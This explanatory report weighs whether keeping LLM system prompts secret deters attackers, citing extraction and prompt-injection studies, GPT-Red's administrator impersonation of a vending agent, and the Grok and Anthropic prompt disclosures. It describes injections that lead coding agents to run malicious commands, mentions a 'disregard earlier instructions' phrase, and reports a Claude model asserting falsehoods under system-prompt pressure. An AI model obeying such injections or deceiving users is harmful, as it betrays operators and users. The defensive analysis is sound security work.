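The chatbot test used GPT-4o and the 150 prompts from the earlier extraction tests. Li and colleagues had generated the prompts for the four lower levels of complexity, starting with simple personas and adding output formats, tools, multi-step logic and finally defenses. The top level contained real, often long prompts from commercial services. An attack succeeded if it made the chatbot reply with a fixed phrase.

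The attacker's copies of the prompts came from six extraction methods of varying quality. The table shows how many of the real prompt's key terms, such as its role, tool names and constraints, each method recovered on average.

| Extraction method | Key terms recovered | Attack success | Adversarial utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% | 27.3 points |
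| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% | 39.3 points |
| Direct requests | 16.5% | 54.0% | 40.7 points |
| RememberTheStart | 20.0% | 66.7% | 53.3 points |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% | 57.3 points |
| ExtraHerO (Li and colleagues' own) | 30.9% | 76.7% | 63.3 points |

The paper's text gives the gain from the weakest method as 6.67%, but its results table implies 27.3 points. The table is probably right, because it agrees with the 6.0% improvement in the abstract. That 6.0% is how much Li and colleagues' method improves on the next best one, not how much having the system prompt helps an attacker.

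Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers by reading the screen. In these tests, the attacker controlled a web page and wanted to stop the agent from finishing its task. The researchers report that prompts from their method helped this attack an average of 30.5% more than prompts from rival methods, although their method did worse on one web agent, BrowserUse.

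### How much of the gain comes from knowing the prompt

The chatbot gains can't all be attributed to knowing the system prompt, because Li and colleagues also changed the wording of the attack. Without the system prompt, the attack was a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions, one of the most familiar kinds of injection. With it, the attack was worded more like an ordinary request and included the extracted text. A model might refuse the command but grant the request, even if the attached text were unrelated to the system prompt.

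The text that output2prompt extracted contained almost none of the real prompts' key terms, yet the attack success rate tripled. Li and colleagues suggest that an attack can tolerate errors in the extracted text as long as the text exposes the important constraints. But constraints are among the key terms that output2prompt almost entirely missed. The new wording, or simply the addition of a longer text, more likely explains most of the 27.3-point increase.

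Comparing the six methods with each other gives a better estimate of how much knowing the prompt helps, because the wording around the extracted text was the same. Attacks using the best extractions had a success rate 36 points higher than attacks using the worst. Success also tended to rise with the share of key terms a method recovered (r = 0.81), so knowing more of the prompt probably did help. The estimate is rough because there were only six methods, and their extractions also differed in length and style. Attaching a prompt from an unrelated application would have been a useful control, to measure how often the reworded attack works without real knowledge of the target's prompt.

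The agent test is cleaner in this respect because its two versions had nearly the same wording. They differed mainly in a detail about the agent's available actions, which the attacker took from the extracted prompt.

GPT-4o is also an old model, and adversarial utility in percentage points will usually be smaller on a more robust model. OpenAI reports a 0.01% success rate for direct attacks on GPT-6 Astra. If knowing the system prompt tripled that rate, the adversarial utility would be only 0.02 points, but an attacker making independent attempts would need about 2,300 tries instead of 6,900 for an even chance of success. Researchers should therefore report both success rates as well as the difference.

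Adversarial utility also can't exceed the success rate of an attacker who has the prompt. In IH-Challenge, the attacking model receives the higher-ranking instructions at the start. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's direct injection scenarios as an expansion of that setup. If GPT-Red also had them when it attacked Astra, its 0.01% success rate is the rate for an attacker who knows the prompt, and hiding the prompt could lower that rate by at most 0.01 percentage points on that test.

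Real attackers may have only part of the prompt. Li and colleagues found that extractions became less faithful as prompts grew longer and more complex, and also when the application showed only the final answer, without the model's reasoning and tool calls. On the six agents, PRSA recovered none of the key terms, while ExtraHerO recovered between 4% and 77%, depending on the agent.

An instruction not to disclose the prompt had a similar effect in another chatbot test, reducing ExtraHerO's share of key terms from 49.9% to 14.6%. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the injection test with these poorer extractions, so it isn't clear whether the instruction also made injection less successful.

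### Changing only what the attacker knows

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled experiment. The researchers built five simulated coding agents from the leaked prompts of commercial products and ran them on Claude 4 Sonnet. An attacking model planted instructions in a tool's description and revised them based on the agent's responses. The attack succeeded if the agent ran a malicious command, whatever the user had asked for. The researchers then varied what the attacking model knew about the agent's internal prompt, which included its system prompt and tool definitions.

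| Simulated agent | No prompt | Related public prompts | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

Knowing the exact prompt added 50 points on average, but the gain ranged from 10 points for Cline to 87 for Cursor. A single figure for adversarial utility can therefore be a poor estimate for any particular application, even when the underlying model is the same.

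Related prompts worked as well as the exact one. Xie and colleagues chose them to represent an attacker who finds an outdated version online. This result suggests that an operator whose prompt has leaked would regain little protection by rewriting it if the new prompt resembled the old one. The kitchen shop might not be safe even if its own prompt had never leaked, since many shops probably give their assistants similar instructions.

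The 20% average without the system prompt may underestimate what an attacker could do. In the same simulation, a handwritten attack from the team's earlier work succeeded 50% of the time, and on both Copilot and Trae it beat the automated attacker even when that attacker had the exact prompt. But the handwritten attack may have drawn on leaked prompts, so its success rate isn't a reliable measure of what an attacker can do without them.

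More feedback might also partly make up for not knowing the exact system prompt. The attacker in this comparison practiced on only two sample user requests. When it had the exact prompt, practicing on eight raised its success rate from 70% to 87%, but Xie and colleagues didn't test eight without the prompt.

On the real products, attacks developed with the exact prompt and eight sample requests succeeded about 50% of the time, while the handwritten attack succeeded only 2% of the time. No automated attacker without the prompt was tested on those products, so it's unknown how much knowing the prompt helps outside the simulation. These were also indirect attacks, so the gain could be different for a customer who types into a chat.

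Smaller pieces of information seem to help less. *AgentDojo* (2024), the injection benchmark for agents, tested how much it helps an attacker to know the names of the user and the model. Correct names raised the success rate by 1.9 points, while wrong guesses significantly weakened the attack. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found that correct names raised the rate by 4.1 points from a baseline of 12.69%, while a wrong name reduced it to 11.1%. Using an extracted prompt that contains invented details could therefore make an attack less likely to succeed.

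Differences in the attacker's knowledge also make published success rates hard to compare. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) argues that every test should state what the attacker knew and could do. For example, *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tests attacks on production agents whose instructions are hidden from the attacker, while IH-Challenge shows the attacker the target model's instructions. A lower success rate in *Agent Hacks Agents* would not show that hiding the instructions had helped, because the models and tasks also differ.

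### An attacker that could practice on a copy

OpenAI's vending machine test shows how an attacker can succeed with limited information about a system. An agent called Vendy, built by Andon Labs, ran the machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talked with customers on Slack, tracked stock, set prices and ordered products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the permitted minimum of $0.50, have Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

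GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by impersonating a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and reported in July that tests of new safeguards were under way.

However, besides a description, GPT-Red had a simulated agent that closely matched the real one. It could attack the simulation first, watch which tools the agent called, and revise its messages. An attacker with such a copy can learn much of what they would learn from reading the system prompt. If a message fails in the simulation, the tool calls may show how far it got, and the failure doesn't alert anyone at the real machine. A customer of the kitchen shop would normally see only the assistant's replies and would have to experiment on the live system.

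The test shows that an operator can't assume an attacker needs a copy of the system prompt if the attacker can practice on something similar. It doesn't show that hiding the prompt is useless. OpenAI reports no comparison in which GPT-Red had the prompt but no simulation, or had neither, so the test doesn't measure how much the prompt helps an attacker.

Access to a similar system may be easy to get. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) makes this point about AI tools that help investigators examine seized devices. A commercial tool gives every customer the same prompts, so a suspect who guesses which product the police use can study it in advance. Prompts probably change between releases, but if Xie and colleagues' results carry over, a closely related version would often be enough.

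*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how much attackers can gain from repeated attempts and feedback, using indirect injections against agents built on seven models. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and at least 78.81% for the other five. Some of this rise comes from the extra attempts alone.

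On IH-Challenge tasks, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its messages in response to the model succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. An operator who hides the prompt but allows unlimited attempts therefore still lets attackers learn about the application from the model's responses.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have argued about this kind of secrecy since long before language models. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should not depend on secrecy, so that its capture by an enemy would do no harm (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used."

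Kerckhoffs's principle allows for the secret key that a cipher needs, because the key is a small part of the system that users can replace if someone steals it. The design is much harder to replace, and many people have to know it. If a system is secure only while its design is secret, one leak can make every copy insecure.

A system prompt is more like a security system's design than its secret key. The shop can't replace it with random characters, because its wording guides the assistant's behavior. Every customer's conversation uses much the same text, and customers can infer parts of it from the assistant's answers.

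*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine learning defenses, allows a defense to keep some information secret if its designers can justify the secrecy and if someone who can query the system cannot extract anything about the secret. System prompts rarely meet that standard. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to extraction.

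A separator chosen at random for each request is a better secret than the system prompt. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes a defense that places such separators around the user's text to set it apart from the instructions. An attacker may know this method without knowing which separator the next request will use.

The value of knowing the list of separators can be calculated if the application chooses each one equally often. Suppose the list contains n separators, a correct guess always defeats the defense, and an attack succeeds with probability p otherwise. An attacker who knows the list guesses correctly with probability 1/n, so the overall chance of success is

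1/n + (1 − 1/n)p

Without the list of separators, an attacker's chance of success is about p. Having the list raises that chance by (1 − p)/n, where n is the number of separators. With 100 separators and p = 2%, the increase is just under one percentage point.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) removes even this advantage by generating a new separator for every request. An attacker also can't extract a separator from one reply and reuse it. The approach follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since knowing how the application generates separators doesn't help an attacker who lacks the random value used for that request. But p may still be high, because models don't always keep instructions separate from a user's text.

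### What secrecy adds to an attacker's costs

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system's design may make it harder to attack, since attackers first have to figure out the design. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it can give the system's owners false confidence and leaves in place flaws that others may find.

The value of secrecy as an extra layer depends partly on how attackers behave. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* compares hidden defenses to a pit covered with leaves, which works best on someone who has never seen it. Hiding helps most when attackers get only one attempt, can't learn from failure and don't share what they find. A public chatbot usually meets none of these conditions. Users can try repeatedly and learn from each reply, and any one of them can post an extracted prompt for everyone to read.

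Hiding the system prompt helps more if the operator can limit attempts. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) challenges Kerckhoffs's principle because standard definitions of security let attackers query the system but not the reverse. A real operator can also gather information about attackers. If the shop requires customers to log in, records attempts to extract the prompt and suspends accounts that keep trying, an attacker may have to act before learning much. Secrecy then gives the shop more time to notice the attack.

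For an attacker who can extract the prompt, the cost of extraction limits the value of hiding it. Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds without the prompt and p₁ the chance with it. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs an average of 1/p₀ or 1/p₁ tries. Extracting the prompt first saves effort if

E + 1/p₁ < 1/p₀

where E is the number of messages needed to extract it. Suppose the prompt raises the success rate from 0.01% to 0.05%. The average number of tries falls from 10,000 to 2,000, so the prompt saves the attacker 8,000 tries. But if extraction takes 20 messages, hiding the prompt costs the attacker only those 20 messages. A prompt can therefore have high adversarial utility even though hiding it provides little protection.

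Hiding the prompt does more against people who never try to extract it. A customer annoyed about a cracked kettle may try a few times to get a larger refund and then give up. If that customer had read the exact wording of the refund rule, they might have noticed the gap about orders with several items and done better. Clarifying the rule would remove this advantage, even if the prompt leaked.

The benefit of secrecy also depends on what the attacker wants. Knowing the system prompt doesn't help a customer get a refund that the payment software would block anyway, but it may help one who only wants the assistant to make an embarrassing promise.

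The shop could measure how much knowing the system prompt helps by running the same automated attacker against its own assistant under three conditions. The attacker would be shown no system prompt, another shop's prompt or the real one, with the same goal and limit on attempts each time. If the real prompt helped no more than the other shop's, keeping its exact wording secret would provide little protection against that attacker.

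## Anthropic and xAI: publishing system prompts

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their own chat products, so anyone can read them without extracting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI companies, lists no published prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

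| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Started | August 2024 | May 2025 |
| Publishes | A core prompt for each model in the Claude apps, with past versions | Prompts for Grok on its website and on X, and text that xAI adds to requests through its API |
| Leaves out | Other versions of the core prompt, tool and feature instructions, and the prompts of Claude Code and Cowork | At least one line that xAI says was in use in July 2025 |

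### What Anthropic's prompts show

Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic started by publishing the system prompts for three models, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and promised to keep them up to date. Anthropic also keeps the old versions, so readers can see what changed.

*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt has a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics. The section appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. Without the published prompts, users might have noticed more refusals but would not have known that Anthropic had written a new rule.

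Deletions are harder to interpret. Fable 5's prompt let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning, and Fable 5.1's prompt doesn't mention the tool for doing so. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to separate blocks of text that follow the core prompt and depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own input can be wrong, but this one is plausible because Anthropic acknowledges that many chats use unpublished versions of the prompt.

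A line removed from the published prompt may therefore still reach Claude in another block. Fable 5.1's prompt also no longer includes a rule against inviting users to keep talking, which Anthropic had added to discourage dependence on the chatbot. Readers can't tell from the published history whether Anthropic dropped the rule or moved it.

The unpublished parts probably matter more to an attacker, because a description of Claude's tools shows what the assistant can do, while a rule about lyrics reveals little of use. The unpublished parts haven't stayed hidden, either. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* describes a leaked text that it presents as the full product prompt, including the instructions for memory and tools.

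Anthropic publishes some of its defenses against direct injection. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian-language page for that model's prompt, includes a version dated November 9. That version tells Claude that Anthropic sometimes appends a reminder to the user's message, and that users can add text that falsely claims to come from Anthropic. Genuine reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions, so Claude should be wary of any that seem to. This rule is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, because knowing it doesn't help an attacker loosen the restrictions with a fake reminder, as long as Claude follows it. Claude may not do so reliably, since models often judge a text's source by its style.

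### What outsiders could see in the Grok incidents

Users discovered the first of Grok's troublesome instructions in February 2025, before xAI published any prompts. The instruction was to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to TechYes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. Because users could easily extract the prompt, it served much the same purpose here as a published one.

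On May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement two days later. According to IT-Online, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies.

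xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change. It also promised a team to watch for problems around the clock and new checks on employees who edit prompts, since whoever made the unauthorized change had bypassed the existing review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes these measures. Publication was therefore a response to the May incident and played no part in exposing it.

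Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, and xAI blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". But Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this line never appeared in the published prompt history. If xAI's explanation was correct, the published prompt was not the one Grok was using.

This was a serious failure, since the purpose of publishing the prompts was to let people catch such changes. The public history still allowed Willison to find the discrepancy. He blamed xAI's manual process and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use. That would prevent accidental gaps, but outsiders would still have to trust that xAI publishes the same text it sends to the model.

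Publishing the prompt was more useful in another July incident. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for its maker's views instead. xAI then added an instruction to give independent answers, and Willison linked to the exact change. Readers could see how xAI had tried to fix the problem, but they couldn't use the prompt to confirm its account of the cause, because the behavior seems to have come from the model's own reasoning.

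The same month, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this as a retreat from openness, then added that it might be a display bug. Some of the text users obtained might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web. He concluded that outsiders couldn't tell what had happened.

It is also unclear how current the repository is. xAI updated three other repositories in September 2026, but its GitHub page that month showed that this one was last updated on November 18, 2025. Grok's prompts may have changed little in those ten months, but the events of July 2025 give readers reason to doubt it.

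### Were attacks more successful after publication?

The Grok incidents are not evidence that publishing prompts helps attackers. People inside xAI made the February and May changes before the company published its prompts, and nobody had to trick the model into disregarding its instructions.

The outside tests of Claude and Grok don't answer the question either. Franco attacked Claude models without an operator's system prompt, so publishing the prompt for Claude's apps didn't directly affect the results. Zheng and colleagues extracted text close to xAI's published prompt from Grok 4.1 Fast, but had no version of the model with an unpublished prompt for comparison.

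Comparing attack success rates before and after publication would be a natural way to look for an effect, but the result could be badly misleading if the model changed at the same time. If p(m, d) is the success rate for model m when its prompt is in state d, either hidden or public, the change someone would observe is

p(new, public) − p(old, hidden) = [p(new, public) − p(new, hidden)] + [p(new, hidden) − p(old, hidden)]

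The first bracket is the effect of publishing the system prompt and the second is the effect of changing the model, but an outsider can measure only their sum.

For example, attacks might succeed 0.05% of the time against the old model and 0.01% against the new one, with both prompts hidden. If publication tripled the new model's rate to 0.03%, the comparison would still show a fall from 0.05%, and publication would appear harmless or even helpful. If the new model were less resistant to attack than the old one, the same comparison could make harmless publication look dangerous.

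A developer may also revise the prompt or add classifiers between the two measurements, and attackers may get better tools. Publication might lead more people to try attacks, which would increase the number that succeed even if the success rate per attempt stayed the same.

August 2024 was a better opportunity to measure the effect of publication, because Anthropic published prompts dated July 12 for models that were already in use. Someone with attack records from July and September could have compared attacks on the same models before and after publication. But Anthropic's Amanda Askell had already discussed Claude's system prompt publicly in March 2024, and Grok's prompt was similarly easy to obtain before May 2025. Many attackers could have known most of either prompt before its official publication, so a comparison would underestimate the effect of publishing a prompt that nobody had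 seen.

A controlled test such as *QueryIPI* avoids this problem by keeping the model fixed and varying what the attacker knows. *QueryIPI* found a large gain, which gives operators a reason to be cautious, although it tested indirect attacks.

### Confidentiality without lying

An operator that doesn't publish its prompt still has to decide what the model should tell users who ask about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow the model to decline to share the text, but discourage having it deny that the text exists.

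Anthropic's rule is in its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Under the constitution's honesty rules, Claude can decline to reveal a system prompt but should not lie to the user about it. The kitchen shop's assistant could therefore tell a customer that it has instructions it can't share, but not that it has none. The constitution also has its own history of extraction. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026.

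OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar default. The assistant may keep privileged instructions confidential, but it may not lie, for instance by denying that there is a system message. This default is a considerable change from the training examples that Wallace, Xiao and colleagues described in 2024, some of which taught a model to mislead users about whether it had a system prompt. OpenAI's published list of changes for the August 2026 revision includes nothing about confidentiality.

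Some secrets are harder to keep when an assistant has to be honest. A customer might ask a shop's assistant whether it has orders to offer store credit before money. "No" would be a lie, and "I can't discuss that" suggests that the answer is yes. PromptKeeper avoids this hint by replacing a leaking reply with one based on a dummy prompt, but the replacement might falsely tell the customer that no such instruction exists.

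Models also don't always follow these rules. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows are false. The finding concerns false claims in general, but denying that it has a prompt, on an operator's instruction, would be one such claim. On the page that introduces the constitution, Anthropic promises to disclose such gaps between Claude's behavior and the company's intentions.

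OpenAI also commits, in its *Model Spec* (2025), to further transparency when it significantly adapts its models' behavior in products such as ChatGPT, including through system messages. It could meet this commitment by describing a change without publishing the prompt. A description would be enough for most users, but it would not let anyone find the kind of discrepancy that Willison found in xAI's account.

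### The case for secrecy

Apart from security, secrecy can keep competitors from copying a prompt. US trade secret law can protect a prompt if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has commercial value because others don't know it. Publishing the prompt would end that protection.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which offers an AI tool for medical questions, sued its rival Pathway Medical under trade secrets law in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that a Pathway co-founder had repeatedly tried to make the tool reveal its full prompt, including the examples in it. It also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

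Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or properly alleged that Pathway had misappropriated one. It also argued that the federal computer fraud law, which OpenEvidence had also invoked, does not apply to public websites.

*Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a more general defense from OpenEvidence's litigation. The defendants said the prompt could not be secret because they had tried to get it by asking the assistant, as any member of the public could. Steptoe compares this to buying a product and taking it apart, which trade secret law generally allows.

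The comparison is reasonable for an assistant that reveals its prompt to anyone who asks. It is weaker if the assistant is instructed to refuse and someone repeatedly deceives it to get the prompt. A person who tricks an employee into revealing a recipe can't defend themselves by saying anyone could have spoken to the employee. It is unclear whether courts will treat deceiving a model the same way. The alleged use of stolen credentials fits the usual idea of improper conduct better, because it would be wrong whatever the assistant disclosed.

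None of this led to a ruling on the question. In response to the defense that Steptoe describes, OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims in that suit but kept its breach of contract claim. It dropped the whole case against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and that it planned to pursue them in the Doximity case.

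A week later, OpenEvidence told another court that it had settled with a third company, Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025)). Only the Doximity case remained. Doximity had asked the judge to dismiss it in September, and in late November OpenEvidence's opponents were accusing it of using the courts to harass competitors, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) calls the Pathway suit perhaps the most closely watched trade secret case in Massachusetts in 2025, even though it ended early.

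An operator can protect a trade secret and still follow OWASP's advice to assume that the prompt will leak. The kitchen shop could enforce its refund limit in code and forbid extraction in its terms of use. If a competitor then copied the prompt, the shop might have a contract claim even if the trade secret claim failed. The shop would first have to find out who had copied it, which is difficult if customers can chat anonymously.

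### The case for disclosure

The argument for disclosure is strongest when a prompt contains judgments that affect users without their knowledge. Grok's prompt, for example, included an instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump. Users would have seen a selection of sources with no sign that xAI had excluded others for political reasons.

The US government has adopted a version of this argument for its own purchases. Executive Order 14319, signed on July 23, 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by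 disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so the order doesn't require anyone to publish the prompt.

The guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), calls for even less by default. It divides the information that agencies can request into two levels.

| Level | What the agency asks for |
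|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy; a summary card for the model, system or data; user resources; a way to report bad outputs |
| Enhanced, if the agency needs more | System prompts, safety filters, bias tests and changes made by resellers, among other things |

At the enhanced level, the guidance focuses mainly on how a prompt instructs the model to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. Agencies can also ask a reseller about any system prompt it has added, since the original developer may not know about it.

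Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government's budget office, which issued it, decides otherwise. It applies to federal buyers, so a private business doesn't have to disclose its system prompt unless it sells a language model to the government.

A disclosure made at the time of purchase can also become outdated. If an employee later changed the prompt, as happened with Grok, the agency would still have the old text. Vought suggests agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features, but a one-line change to a prompt might not count as a feature.

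European rules are similar. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, commits companies that sign its safety chapter to include the system prompt in a report on the model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office and need not be public in full. Giving a prompt only to a regulator or a buyer can preserve its value as a trade secret without giving it to attackers, but independent readers like Willison then can't check the text against the model's behavior.
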